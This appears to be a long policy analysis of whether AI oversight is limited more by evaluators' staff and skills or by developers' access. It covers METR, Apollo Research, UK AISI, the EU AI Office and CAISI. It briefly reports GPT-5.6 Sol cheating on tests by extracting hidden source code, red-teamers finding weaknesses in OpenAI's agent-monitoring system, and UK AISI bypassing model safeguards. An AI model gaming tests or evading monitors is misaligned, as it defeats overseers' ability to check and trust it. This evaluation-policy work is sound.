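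In a 2024 online discussion of how much Anthropic was doing to support outside evaluation, a member of METR's staff wrote that they thought companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. They acknowledged that METR was "somewhat capacity constrained" and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for all the top companies at short notice. But they said it would be misleading to suppose that Anthropic was eager for outside oversight and simply had nobody useful to call on.

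Their reason was that many useful checks need little labour. METR could comment on a proposed safety policy or testing plan, go through a checklist of good practice, or place an employee inside a company to observe its processes. These all take less work than a full evaluation. This fits the low staffing estimates that Stein and colleagues collected for reviewing risk documents.

METR's early experience explains some of the frustration over access. When the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested OpenAI's GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model and never had the released version, which had abilities that earlier versions lacked, including a longer context window. METR later said that its early work for OpenAI and Anthropic was entirely under confidentiality agreements and should not count as an audit.

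The 2024 comment carries some weight because METR admitted a shortage of its own even though it had an interest in blaming developers. But it was one staff member's judgement, and access has improved since. In July 2026, Apollo Research wrote that outside testing before release had largely become standard practice, which had been far from certain two years earlier.

Developers have also allowed some of the low-labour checks METR had in mind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence and answered more than two dozen questions. A large team working only from the published report would have had neither the evidence nor the answers.

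### Dependence on consent

On a stronger version of the access view, evaluators are scarce partly because developers can refuse access. An organisation will hesitate to hire and train people for work that a developer can end at any time. METR said as much before its 2024 comment, when it wrote that its expansion would depend partly on whether governments mandated access and whether companies granted what it needed. It also listed whether it could hire the right people, so access was not the whole explanation.

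Auditors' skills also depend on access. Apollo Research describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which companies hesitate to open their training runs to outsiders who lack the relevant expertise, and outsiders can't gain that expertise without seeing training runs. Casper and colleagues worried in 2024 that black-box audits could become a permanent norm, because researchers outside the companies would struggle to develop better methods, and deeper access would then seem less worthwhile. They noted that some companies had lobbied to limit audits to black-box access. Google told the EU during the drafting of the AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

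Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, made a similar argument in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Companies grant access voluntarily, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks were all "downstream of this problem". This is plausible for testing windows and access, which the developer controls. It is less convincing for benchmarks, because a legal right of access would not lower the price of the materials some of them need. Axios reports that a previously unknown software flaw, which one evaluator wanted for a realistic hacking test, can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

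Evaluators' dependence on companies' consent may also affect what they are willing to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed two new state laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*) that evaluators had admitted they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. She asked what they weren't saying. Her account is second-hand and doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator softened. But a softened finding would leave little public trace, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that evaluators don't soften findings.

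If she is right, more staff would not solve the problem, because a larger evaluator would still depend on the company's goodwill. Deeper voluntary access could make the problem worse, since an evaluator working inside the company would have more to lose by offending it.

Changing who pays would remove only part of this pressure. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. A developer could no longer punish a critical evaluator by withholding payment, but it could still refuse that evaluator access unless the law required it to cooperate.

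*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluations make sense only if regulations require independent audits and action on worrying results, that no such regulations exist, and that evaluation work diverts effort from getting them passed. One commenter on the post replied that regulations do exist and that evaluators' work often helped to pass them. Laws do exist, but many of them don't grant a right of entry. In September 2026, for example, California's governor signed laws on standards for independent verification organisations and on a registry of evaluators, but left a group of experts, due to report in November, to consider whether to require embedded evaluators.

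### Whether entry is useful without inspectors

Defenders of the capacity view reply that a right of entry is useless if nobody can use it. Casper and colleagues cite nuclear inspections to show that outsiders can examine sensitive sites securely. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out those inspections, employs more than 300 expert inspectors from about 80 countries, so its example supports building up a permanent staff as much as it supports granting access.

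Outsiders have already had trouble using the access they get. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material to review in that time that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. More time or more people would have helped.

Some problems would remain even if auditors had enough expertise and governments had enough capacity. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

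Requiring assessments by law can also have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may find it harder to persuade such companies to make deeper changes. An evaluator invited by the company may get more help from staff, but Bauer-Kahan's account suggests it may be more cautious in its reports in return.

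The reply is strongest for white-box analysis and inspections of training data, where few outsiders have the necessary skills. It is weaker for the simpler checks that METR described. A few competent people with a right to read documents, question staff and compare the answers with internal records could start work almost immediately. They might also affect developers they never visit. Casper and colleagues argue that having to document decisions for auditors can deter developers from taking risks. But this works only if developers believe the inspectors would recognise a serious problem.

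### Verifying claims without revealing secrets

Several techniques aim to let outsiders check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. Casper and colleagues describe one in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and its data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real version. Another lets auditors run white-box methods remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers. Apollo Research suggests something similar for training data. The evaluator writes instructions for an AI system to look for signs of scheming, the developer runs the system over the data, and the evaluator receives only the scores.

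Evaluators have secrets too, such as unpublished test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a workable system has to protect both developers and evaluators. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also look for ways to secure remote evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing and to protect evaluators as well as the developer's data.

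How well such techniques work depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research distinguishes "diffuse" secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" ones, which fit into a few sentences. Training data is mostly diffuse, so a company can let an evaluator analyse it on company machines and limit how much data leaves those machines. A new training algorithm is concentrated. Once an evaluator understands it, no technical control can make them forget it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

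Other gaps are technical. Casper and colleagues warn that some results that seem harmless could let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, so someone would have to settle disputes over what auditors may request. Apollo Research expects that evaluators would almost certainly need to see some raw data to write good instructions for the scoring system. They would also need a way to confirm that the developer had run the system on the right data.

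If confidentiality limits oversight, these techniques are valuable because they let a developer agree to checks that would otherwise be too risky. They do nothing about a testing window that is too short, a developer that picks its own assessor, or a company that doesn't want its mistakes found. They could still make that unwillingness easier to recognise, since a developer that turns down a secure method can less easily blame confidentiality.

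On the capacity view, secure access systems could make the shortage worse. Building and checking them takes security engineers who also understand AI evaluation, and evaluators may work more slowly when they can't look at the material directly. The simplest versions need fewer new experts. In one, an outside evaluator writes tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and sends back the results. Apollo Research recommends that developers start doing this straight away.

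## The supply of evaluators outside government

METR, probably the best-known outside evaluator of frontier models, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). An older METR job advertisement, *Head of People*, gives the number as about 20, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* gives it as 30 in April 2026. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams.

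METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is large. METR accepts no money from frontier AI companies or their employees, although it uses a lot of free computing from the companies.

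Most of the other evaluators have narrower specialisms. Unlike the rest, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) mainly argues for audits and works out how to do them. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported AVERI's finances at its launch in January 2026, and most of the other figures below come from CNBC.

| Evaluator | Specialism | Size and money |
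|---|---|---|
| METR | What AI agents can do alone; loss of human control | Under 50 staff; about $71 million in commitments |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | Small; charges for its work |
| Transluce | AI research and evaluation | Small non-profit |
| SecureBio | What models can do in biology | Non-profit |
| Vals AI | Benchmarks for particular industries | About 30 staff, up from 8 earlier in 2026; $40 million funding round |
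| AVERI | Promoting and designing audits | $7.5 million raised of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Testing Anthropic's safeguards and models from inside the company | Anthropic pays for the work |

Investors are also funding evaluation, though not necessarily the checking of safety claims. LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding in January, more than twice what METR raised. It rates models using feedback from millions of users and sells evaluations to AI companies that want to improve their products. LMArena's funding and Vals AI's hiring suggest that an evaluator with paying customers can grow quickly. But an evaluator that can measure whether lawyers like a model's answers can't necessarily tell whether the model could help make a pathogen.

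Large professional firms could probably add staff faster than the non-profits. CNBC includes accounting and auditing firms in the field, but its example is Accenture, which is better known for consulting. Such firms know how to run a large assessment, though they may have few people who can test a frontier model in depth. They also sell other services. NPR reported that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, so Accenture could lose more than one contract if it wrote a damning report.

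The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Kevin Werbach, who heads a centre on accountable AI at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the evaluation field was "not robust enough right now". CNBC gave METR's size as an example.

### The $503,000 salary

Business Insider visited METR's Berkeley office in July 2026 and reported that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The Chinese financial site 金融界 combined these two facts in the headline of *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which says that even $500,000 a year can't attract people. Neither account identifies a job at that salary that went unfilled. The figure is also the top of METR's range, so it may apply only to the most senior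 jobs.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but that a shortage of talent was holding it back. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially questions about how AI systems reason internally. Governments, companies and even religious groups were asking METR for help.

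METR's finances support Barnes's account. Paying 50 people the maximum salary of $503,000 would cost METR about $25 million a year, so $71 million would cover nearly three years of salaries. METR would have other costs, but it would pay most people less than the maximum.

METR's own account of its hiring is more positive. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, it told supporters that strong interest from candidates had helped it hire excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes, and that it had given permanent jobs to some of its best contractors. Organisations tend to give donors good news, but its staff numbers show that METR was still growing. It could find some good people, though fewer than it wanted.

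METR may have difficulty hiring partly because its salaries don't match developers' total compensation. METR's *Careers* promises base pay "competitive with top AI labs", but Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that its staff get no shares. For someone at a fast-growing AI company, shares can be worth far more than salary, so a $503,000 job could still mean a large pay cut.

METR is also selective. Candidates may face a coding test, take-home work, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. This caution is reasonable, since one weak analyst could damage an evaluator's reputation with developers and the public. But it means some of the unfilled demand is for exceptional people, and a field with more routine work could hire more widely.

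The price signal is fairly convincing for METR, which has gained money faster than skilled people, but less so for the whole field. AVERI had raised little more than half of what it wanted when it launched. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", referring to who would pay evaluators over the long term. One good year of donations doesn't guarantee a non-profit long-term funding, and without it people may hesitate to leave secure jobs.

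Barnes also compared talent only with money, so she didn't contradict the METR employee who in 2024 called access the bigger bottleneck.

### The skills an evaluator needs

Evaluators aren't interchangeable, so a staff count doesn't fully measure their supply. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, a term the British government uses for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result. The interviewees agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how to apply these and how much of each was necessary. For frontier models, the technical work alone covers several jobs.

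Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The evaluator has to give the model suitable tools and instructions, then read its work closely enough to tell success from cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model repeatedly cheated on difficult tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the answer. A tester who looked only at the scores would have overestimated its ability.

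Evaluators also need people to design tests, and AI agents are so far too bad at this to make up for a shortage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined what current models can contribute to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR tested models available in late 2026, and later ones may do better. The study had 11 contributors, which is a lot for an organisation with about 25 technical staff.

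Few biologists and cybersecurity specialists also know how to test AI, but a small number who do can achieve a lot. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2026 one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, work that even a large team trained to review policy documents could not have done.

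Evaluators need their own security staff because developers trust them with secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Silos protect developers, but they presumably also stop colleagues from helping each other, so a team of 40 can't always put its best person on a problem. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

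Statistics matters because a few lucky or unlucky runs can change an evaluation's conclusion, and so can the choice of statistical model. METR published a note in March 2026 on how much modelling choices affected its best-known measurement, the length of task that an AI agent can complete. Audit practice requires other skills, such as deciding which claims to check, keeping records of the evidence and knowing what the law requires.

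The scarcest evaluators are probably those who can design and interpret tests of AI models' dangerous abilities, particularly if they also know biology or hacking. METR's hiring difficulties and the failure of AI-designed tests both suggest this, although nobody has published vacancies and pay for each skill separately. Statisticians and auditors are easier to find. They would still need to learn how AI models behave, but that should take much less time than learning two professions from scratch.

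### Conflicts of interest

Independence rules reduce the number of people who can work on a given assessment. Many of the people who know the most about frontier models gained that knowledge at the companies that build them. Barnes worked at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder. People with this background may own shares in a developer or have friends there.

Evaluators disagree about which funding is acceptable. METR refuses payment from AI companies. Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price but never lets payment depend on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR's rules would forbid. Apollo's paid work would count as "second-party" assessment under the definitions in Groves and colleagues' study, because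 Apollo has a contract with the company under review. A third party has no such contract, and few organisations could examine an unreleased model without one.

Stricter conflict-of-interest rules leave fewer people eligible to evaluate AI developers. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. In a hypothetical pool of 100 qualified people, suppose 48 hold shares, eight in each of six developers. Apollo's rule would leave 92 people eligible to assess any one developer, while a rule excluding anyone with shares in any of the six would leave only 52 eligible to work. The stricter rule is justifiable because someone who owns shares in OpenAI might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic.

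A cooling-off period makes a former employee wait before assessing their old company, or makes an evaluator wait before joining a company they have assessed. Apollo's published summary of its rules doesn't mention one. A two-year wait would exclude people who left recently and have the most useful knowledge of the company's current systems. It could also discourage applicants who hope to work at a developer later. Letting people sell their shares would exclude or discourage fewer evaluators, and selling is easier once a company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do.

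Evaluators who sell their shares in AI companies may still have friends there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. The comparison seems reasonable, but a large accounting firm can usually send somebody else, while an evaluator with a few dozen staff might have nobody else who understands the subject.

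Looser conflict-of-interest rules may also make readers trust even a sound report less, because they can't easily tell whether friendship or the hope of a future job softened a conclusion. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks them to answer questions about conflicts of interest. Disclosure keeps more people available than a ban would, but leaves readers to judge how much each conflict matters.

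### Training and accreditation

Most evaluators seem to learn on the job, after a research degree or time at an AI developer, and small organisations can't spare many experienced staff to teach them.

Formal qualifications might help people from neighbouring fields start evaluating AI sooner. Groves and colleagues distinguish certification, which recognises a competent person, from accreditation, which recognises a competent organisation. They recommend modular certificates, so that someone could show general competence in risk management and then specialise in one kind of system or industry. A bank auditor, for instance, could use most of what they already know and take the modules on AI.

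Interviewees generally supported certification schemes for assessors but disagreed about who should run them. Some warned that certificates might not make practice consistent enough to improve the quality of assessments. Standards cause a similar problem because they specify what to cover, and assessors may cover nothing else. A syllabus based on today's tests could be out of date before many people had qualified. For biology or hacking tests, a certificate would probably also be weaker evidence of an assessor's skill than a trial on a real model.

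Accrediting organisations also takes time. In November 2025, Apollo was still working towards certification under three standards for information security and AI management. Such certification can reassure a developer that an evaluator will protect its secrets, but it is little evidence of whether the evaluator would notice a dangerous model.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance lists both skills and access to information as barriers, so training more people would address only part of the problem it describes. Groves and colleagues also ask governments to support training through national skills programmes, but their interviewees expected the profession to grow mainly through regulation and market demand. Painter, who is more optimistic about speed, told Business Insider that the field could grow very quickly once either industry norms or government rules became clear, and that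 more employees of AI companies might then join METR even though they would get no shares. He would like this to happen, but his forecast fits the rapid growth at Vals AI, where customers already existed.

### Six teams of six

Embedded evaluators give a simple way to compare supply with demand. METR has placed six people inside Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If each of six leading developers took a team that size, the total would be

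6 developers × 6 evaluators = 36 people

The teams would need 36 evaluators, which is 11 more than the technical staff METR lists. METR, Vals AI and AVERI together would have fewer than 95 people even if AVERI filled all 14 of its planned posts, so the teams would need more than a third of them. Many of these people work in operations or policy, or write commercial benchmarks. Apollo, Transluce, SecureBio, Redwood and Faculty have others who could help. The field could therefore probably find the 36 evaluators, but it would have to give up much of its other work.

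The teams themselves need some of that work. Someone outside the company has to build new tests, check the statistics and keep the evidence secure. If each embedded evaluator needs one such colleague, the total rises to 72. That ratio is a guess, and it could be too high because teams could share some of the tests.

A shortage of particular skills could limit oversight more than the total number of evaluators does. If every team needed its own biologist and its own hacker who understood AI evaluation, the six companies would need six of each at once. When METR's team started at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

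METR's recent output gives some idea of how much work its present staff can do. Its list of updates shows eight assessments of individual companies between March and early November 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. METR also produced a joint report on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. This pattern may reflect which companies invited METR in as much as the size of its staff. Either way, regular assessments of all six developers would be a large increase.

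Hiring the missing people could take about a year. METR added at most 19 staff between April and October 2026. At that rate, it would need more than nine months to recruit 30 people for the other five companies, even if every recruit went straight to work inside a developer. If METR added only 10 staff in that period, recruiting 30 would take 18 months. Several organisations hiring at once could fill the posts faster, unless they mainly took staff from each other.

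Money would be a smaller obstacle. At $503,000 each, 36 evaluators would cost about $18 million a year in salaries, or roughly a quarter of what METR raised in six months. The developers also employ many people with relevant experience. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. Hiring 36 evaluators would take less than 3 percent of those who signed, although not all of them could do the work and many would have to give up shares to take it.

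## Whether governments can hire evaluators and act in time

UK AISI employs many technical specialists but has no legal right to inspect developers, so it tests models when developers agree. The EU AI Office has the opposite problem. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine developers that refuse, but it has struggled to recruit. Comparing the two may be the best available test of whether staff or legal power matters more, although they also differ in other ways.

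The table also includes CAISI, the American body. The budgets for UK AISI and the AI Office, most of their pay figures, and UK AISI's staff numbers come from Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Soares (2026) got the AI Office's newer staff numbers from a Commission official and reported them in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

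| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250, including about 90 technical (August 2025) | 145, including 72 in the two units that enforce the rules (July 2026) | A small team |
| Early budget | £100 million | €46.5 million | Up to $10 million (2024) |
| Pay | About £156,000 at the top of one specialist grade | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | Up to $197,200 on the ordinary federal scale |
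| Hiring | Exempt from open competition for some specialist jobs | Several months | Three to six months by the faster federal routes |
| Power over developers | None; companies agree to tests | Can demand information and model access, order changes and impose fines | None; companies agree to tests |
| Main work so far | Model tests, many before release | Compliance talks and requests for information | Model tests |

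The AI Office's total headcount overstates its capacity for oversight, because some of its six units promote AI research and innovation. Of the 72 people in the two enforcement units, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave nearly the same number for the unit that evaluates models. By any of these counts, UK AISI had more technical staff in 2025 than the AI Office had enforcement staff of all kinds a year later.

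### How UK AISI got round the pay limits

British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), UK AISI asked for help in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

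The regulator responded with what it calls "Class Approvals", which let UK AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition if the jobs were of an agreed type and the candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews. The regulator monitored these appointments and allowed more of them as UK AISI's reporting improved. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

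In most departments, the top salary for a digital specialist at grade 7, a rank below senior management, was £78,000 (Markson 2025, *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention*). UK AISI got around this limit by booking salaries as research and development, which let it pay about double. British public accounts treat research as capital spending, like a new building, which is separate from the running-costs budget that normally covers salaries.

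Double the usual pay ceiling is about £156,000, which is high for government. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote the use of AI across departments (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). UK AISI could therefore offer a specialist almost as much as another department offered a director, though far less than the leading developers pay.

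In 2024 it advertised up to $170,829 for senior jobs such as head of engineering, but at most £47,000 for someone to oversee work on AI's effects on society, according to a Reuters report carried by Fox News. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Reuters that it compared its salaries with industry's but that the best technical recruits wanted more than money.

Perrigo reported in TIME in 2024 that Jade Leung, for example, took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI for UK AISI in October 2023 because she wanted a body that represented the public to help decide how to govern AI. UK AISI also offers recruits privileged access to leading companies' models and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. An agency that could only read published documents would probably have recruited fewer of these people, even at the same salary.

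Other public bodies may find UK AISI's arrangements hard to copy in full. The recruitment exceptions are meant for urgent needs and fixed periods. Booking salaries as research suits an organisation that mostly does research, but an inspectorate that mainly checks company records might struggle to justify it.

### Recruitment in Brussels

The AI Office has to use the European Commission's pay scales. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that these left little room to attract people from private companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. At the exchange rate Transformer used, UK AISI's £156,000 is about $210,000, compared with a maximum of $120,000 in the AI Office's advertisements. The gap is smaller after tax, because UK AISI staff pay British income tax while EU staff pay little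 tax.

Hiring takes several months. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for a legal job at the AI Office, requires candidates to register in a central database, apply separately for the job, and pass a standard test for their grade before the Commission can appoint them. They also have an interview and a medical examination, and must be EU citizens who know two EU languages. The first contract lasts a year, including nine months of probation, and extensions can bring the total to six years. An evaluator may therefore have to leave just as their experience becomes most useful.

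Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, said that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. These people had the skills and wanted the job, so the obstacle was the hiring procedure. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that expertise was also scarce. Few European nationals had it, she said, and many of those who did had moved to the United States or to European centres of AI such as London and Paris. UK AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many of its technical jobs, so it can choose from a much larger group.

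National regulators can have the same trouble on a smaller scale. After Italy's data-protection authority temporarily shut down ChatGPT in the country in 2023, it tried to hire four AI experts. A dozen candidates withdrew over pay and other issues, and a member of the authority's board told Reuters that "so far we have lost".

The AI Office has grown slowly, taking two years to reach the size that the Commission announced before it opened. In May 2024 the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Soon afterwards Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire another 53. By July 2026 the office had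 145 staff.

The European Commission has proposed 38 extra staff for enforcement. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described this expansion as already under way, but it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimated about 40 openings during 2027, which are probably the same posts, and reserved the right to postpone or cancel them. The openings include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so only some of them would go to people who can test a model.

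The two enforcement units had 71 staff in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), so 40 more would bring them to 111. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, said more than 150 would probably be needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 for the two units. Both numbers are rough, but even the lower is well above what the Commission plans.

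The office does have skilled people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament that most of the AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Its early recruits came from Oxford, Google and UK AISI, but at least two AI Office staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

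### Voluntary tests and compulsory questions

UK AISI had completed two tests of unreleased models by the time Perrigo profiled Leung in 2024, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years. Its experts had found ways round the safeguards of every system they attacked, but the work was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting dangerous biological answers from one model, and more than seven hours for one released six months later.

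These results took skilled attackers and many hours of work, which supports the view that staff matter. They also depended entirely on developers agreeing to early tests. If a company withheld its next model, UK AISI would have to wait for the public version or ask ministers to apply pressure.

The AI Office has much greater powers. It can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

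The Commission first used these powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after getting them, when it sent developers formal requests for information. (A law firm's account gives 29 August, but the press had already reported the requests by then.) Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitored models after release, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright law.

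The requests had legal force, but a developer could probably have ignored the first one without immediate punishment. The AI Office headed them "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* warned companies that they could face the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. Euractiv reported that the Commission could send a second request if a company didn't answer the first, and that a fine could follow if the company didn't answer the second.

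*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about their recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Answers to such questions could reveal things that UK AISI would never learn by testing a model. But the companies write the answers, so someone still has to check them. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, a group of non-profits, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules rested on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

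Testing even one model for dangerous abilities could strain the AI Office. If the work takes 10 people for a month, the low end of the range that Stein and colleagues collected, the office would need about a quarter of its safety unit. If it takes 100 people, both enforcement units together wouldn't have enough staff.

The AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and the Commission has announced a panel of 60 experts to support enforcement (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An advisory panel can help choose tests and interpret results, but it is less useful for weeks of hands-on testing because its members have other jobs.

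### Other explanations for the difference

UK AISI has published far more findings about models than the AI Office, but it also started earlier. The British government launched UK AISI in 2023, while the AI Office opened in 2024 and couldn't compel developers to do anything until August 2026. Comparing their results therefore means comparing about three years of testing with a few months of enforcement.

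The AI Office also has well over 100 responsibilities, from compliance with technical rules to fines, while UK AISI can concentrate on research into advanced models. Uuk suggested that this difference might partly explain why UK AISI had hired faster, although he still found it hard to understand why the AI Office was so much less ambitious. A regulator also needs lawyers and careful records, because companies can challenge its decisions in court. Some of the AI Office's 34 compliance staff do work that UK AISI doesn't need.

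The effect of developers' goodwill is harder to isolate. Companies may be more open with UK AISI because it can't fine them, and if Parliament gave it that power, its relations with them might become more formal. European law may also make British testing easier, because a developer that has to tell EU regulators how much access it gives outsiders has an extra reason to let UK AISI test its models.

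The AI Office may also have held back for reasons unrelated to staff. The Commission calls compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that Commission leaders had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries didn't follow.

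Despite these complications, the comparison is evidence that governments can hire AI specialists, contrary to the strongest version of the capacity view. The British government hired about 90 technical staff within two years, once it had relaxed its rules on pay and recruitment. The comparison also suggests that the AI Office is now limited by staff and UK AISI by access. With 50 more technical staff, the AI Office could test models whose developers have no right to refuse, while UK AISI could run more tests but only on what companies chose to show it.

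### CAISI and federal pay

CAISI has less money than either European body. In 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed it up to $10 million, less than a tenth of what the British government gave UK AISI to start with. Like UK AISI, it relies on agreements with developers for access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the US government's teams of AI experts, including CAISI's, as typically small and overextended.

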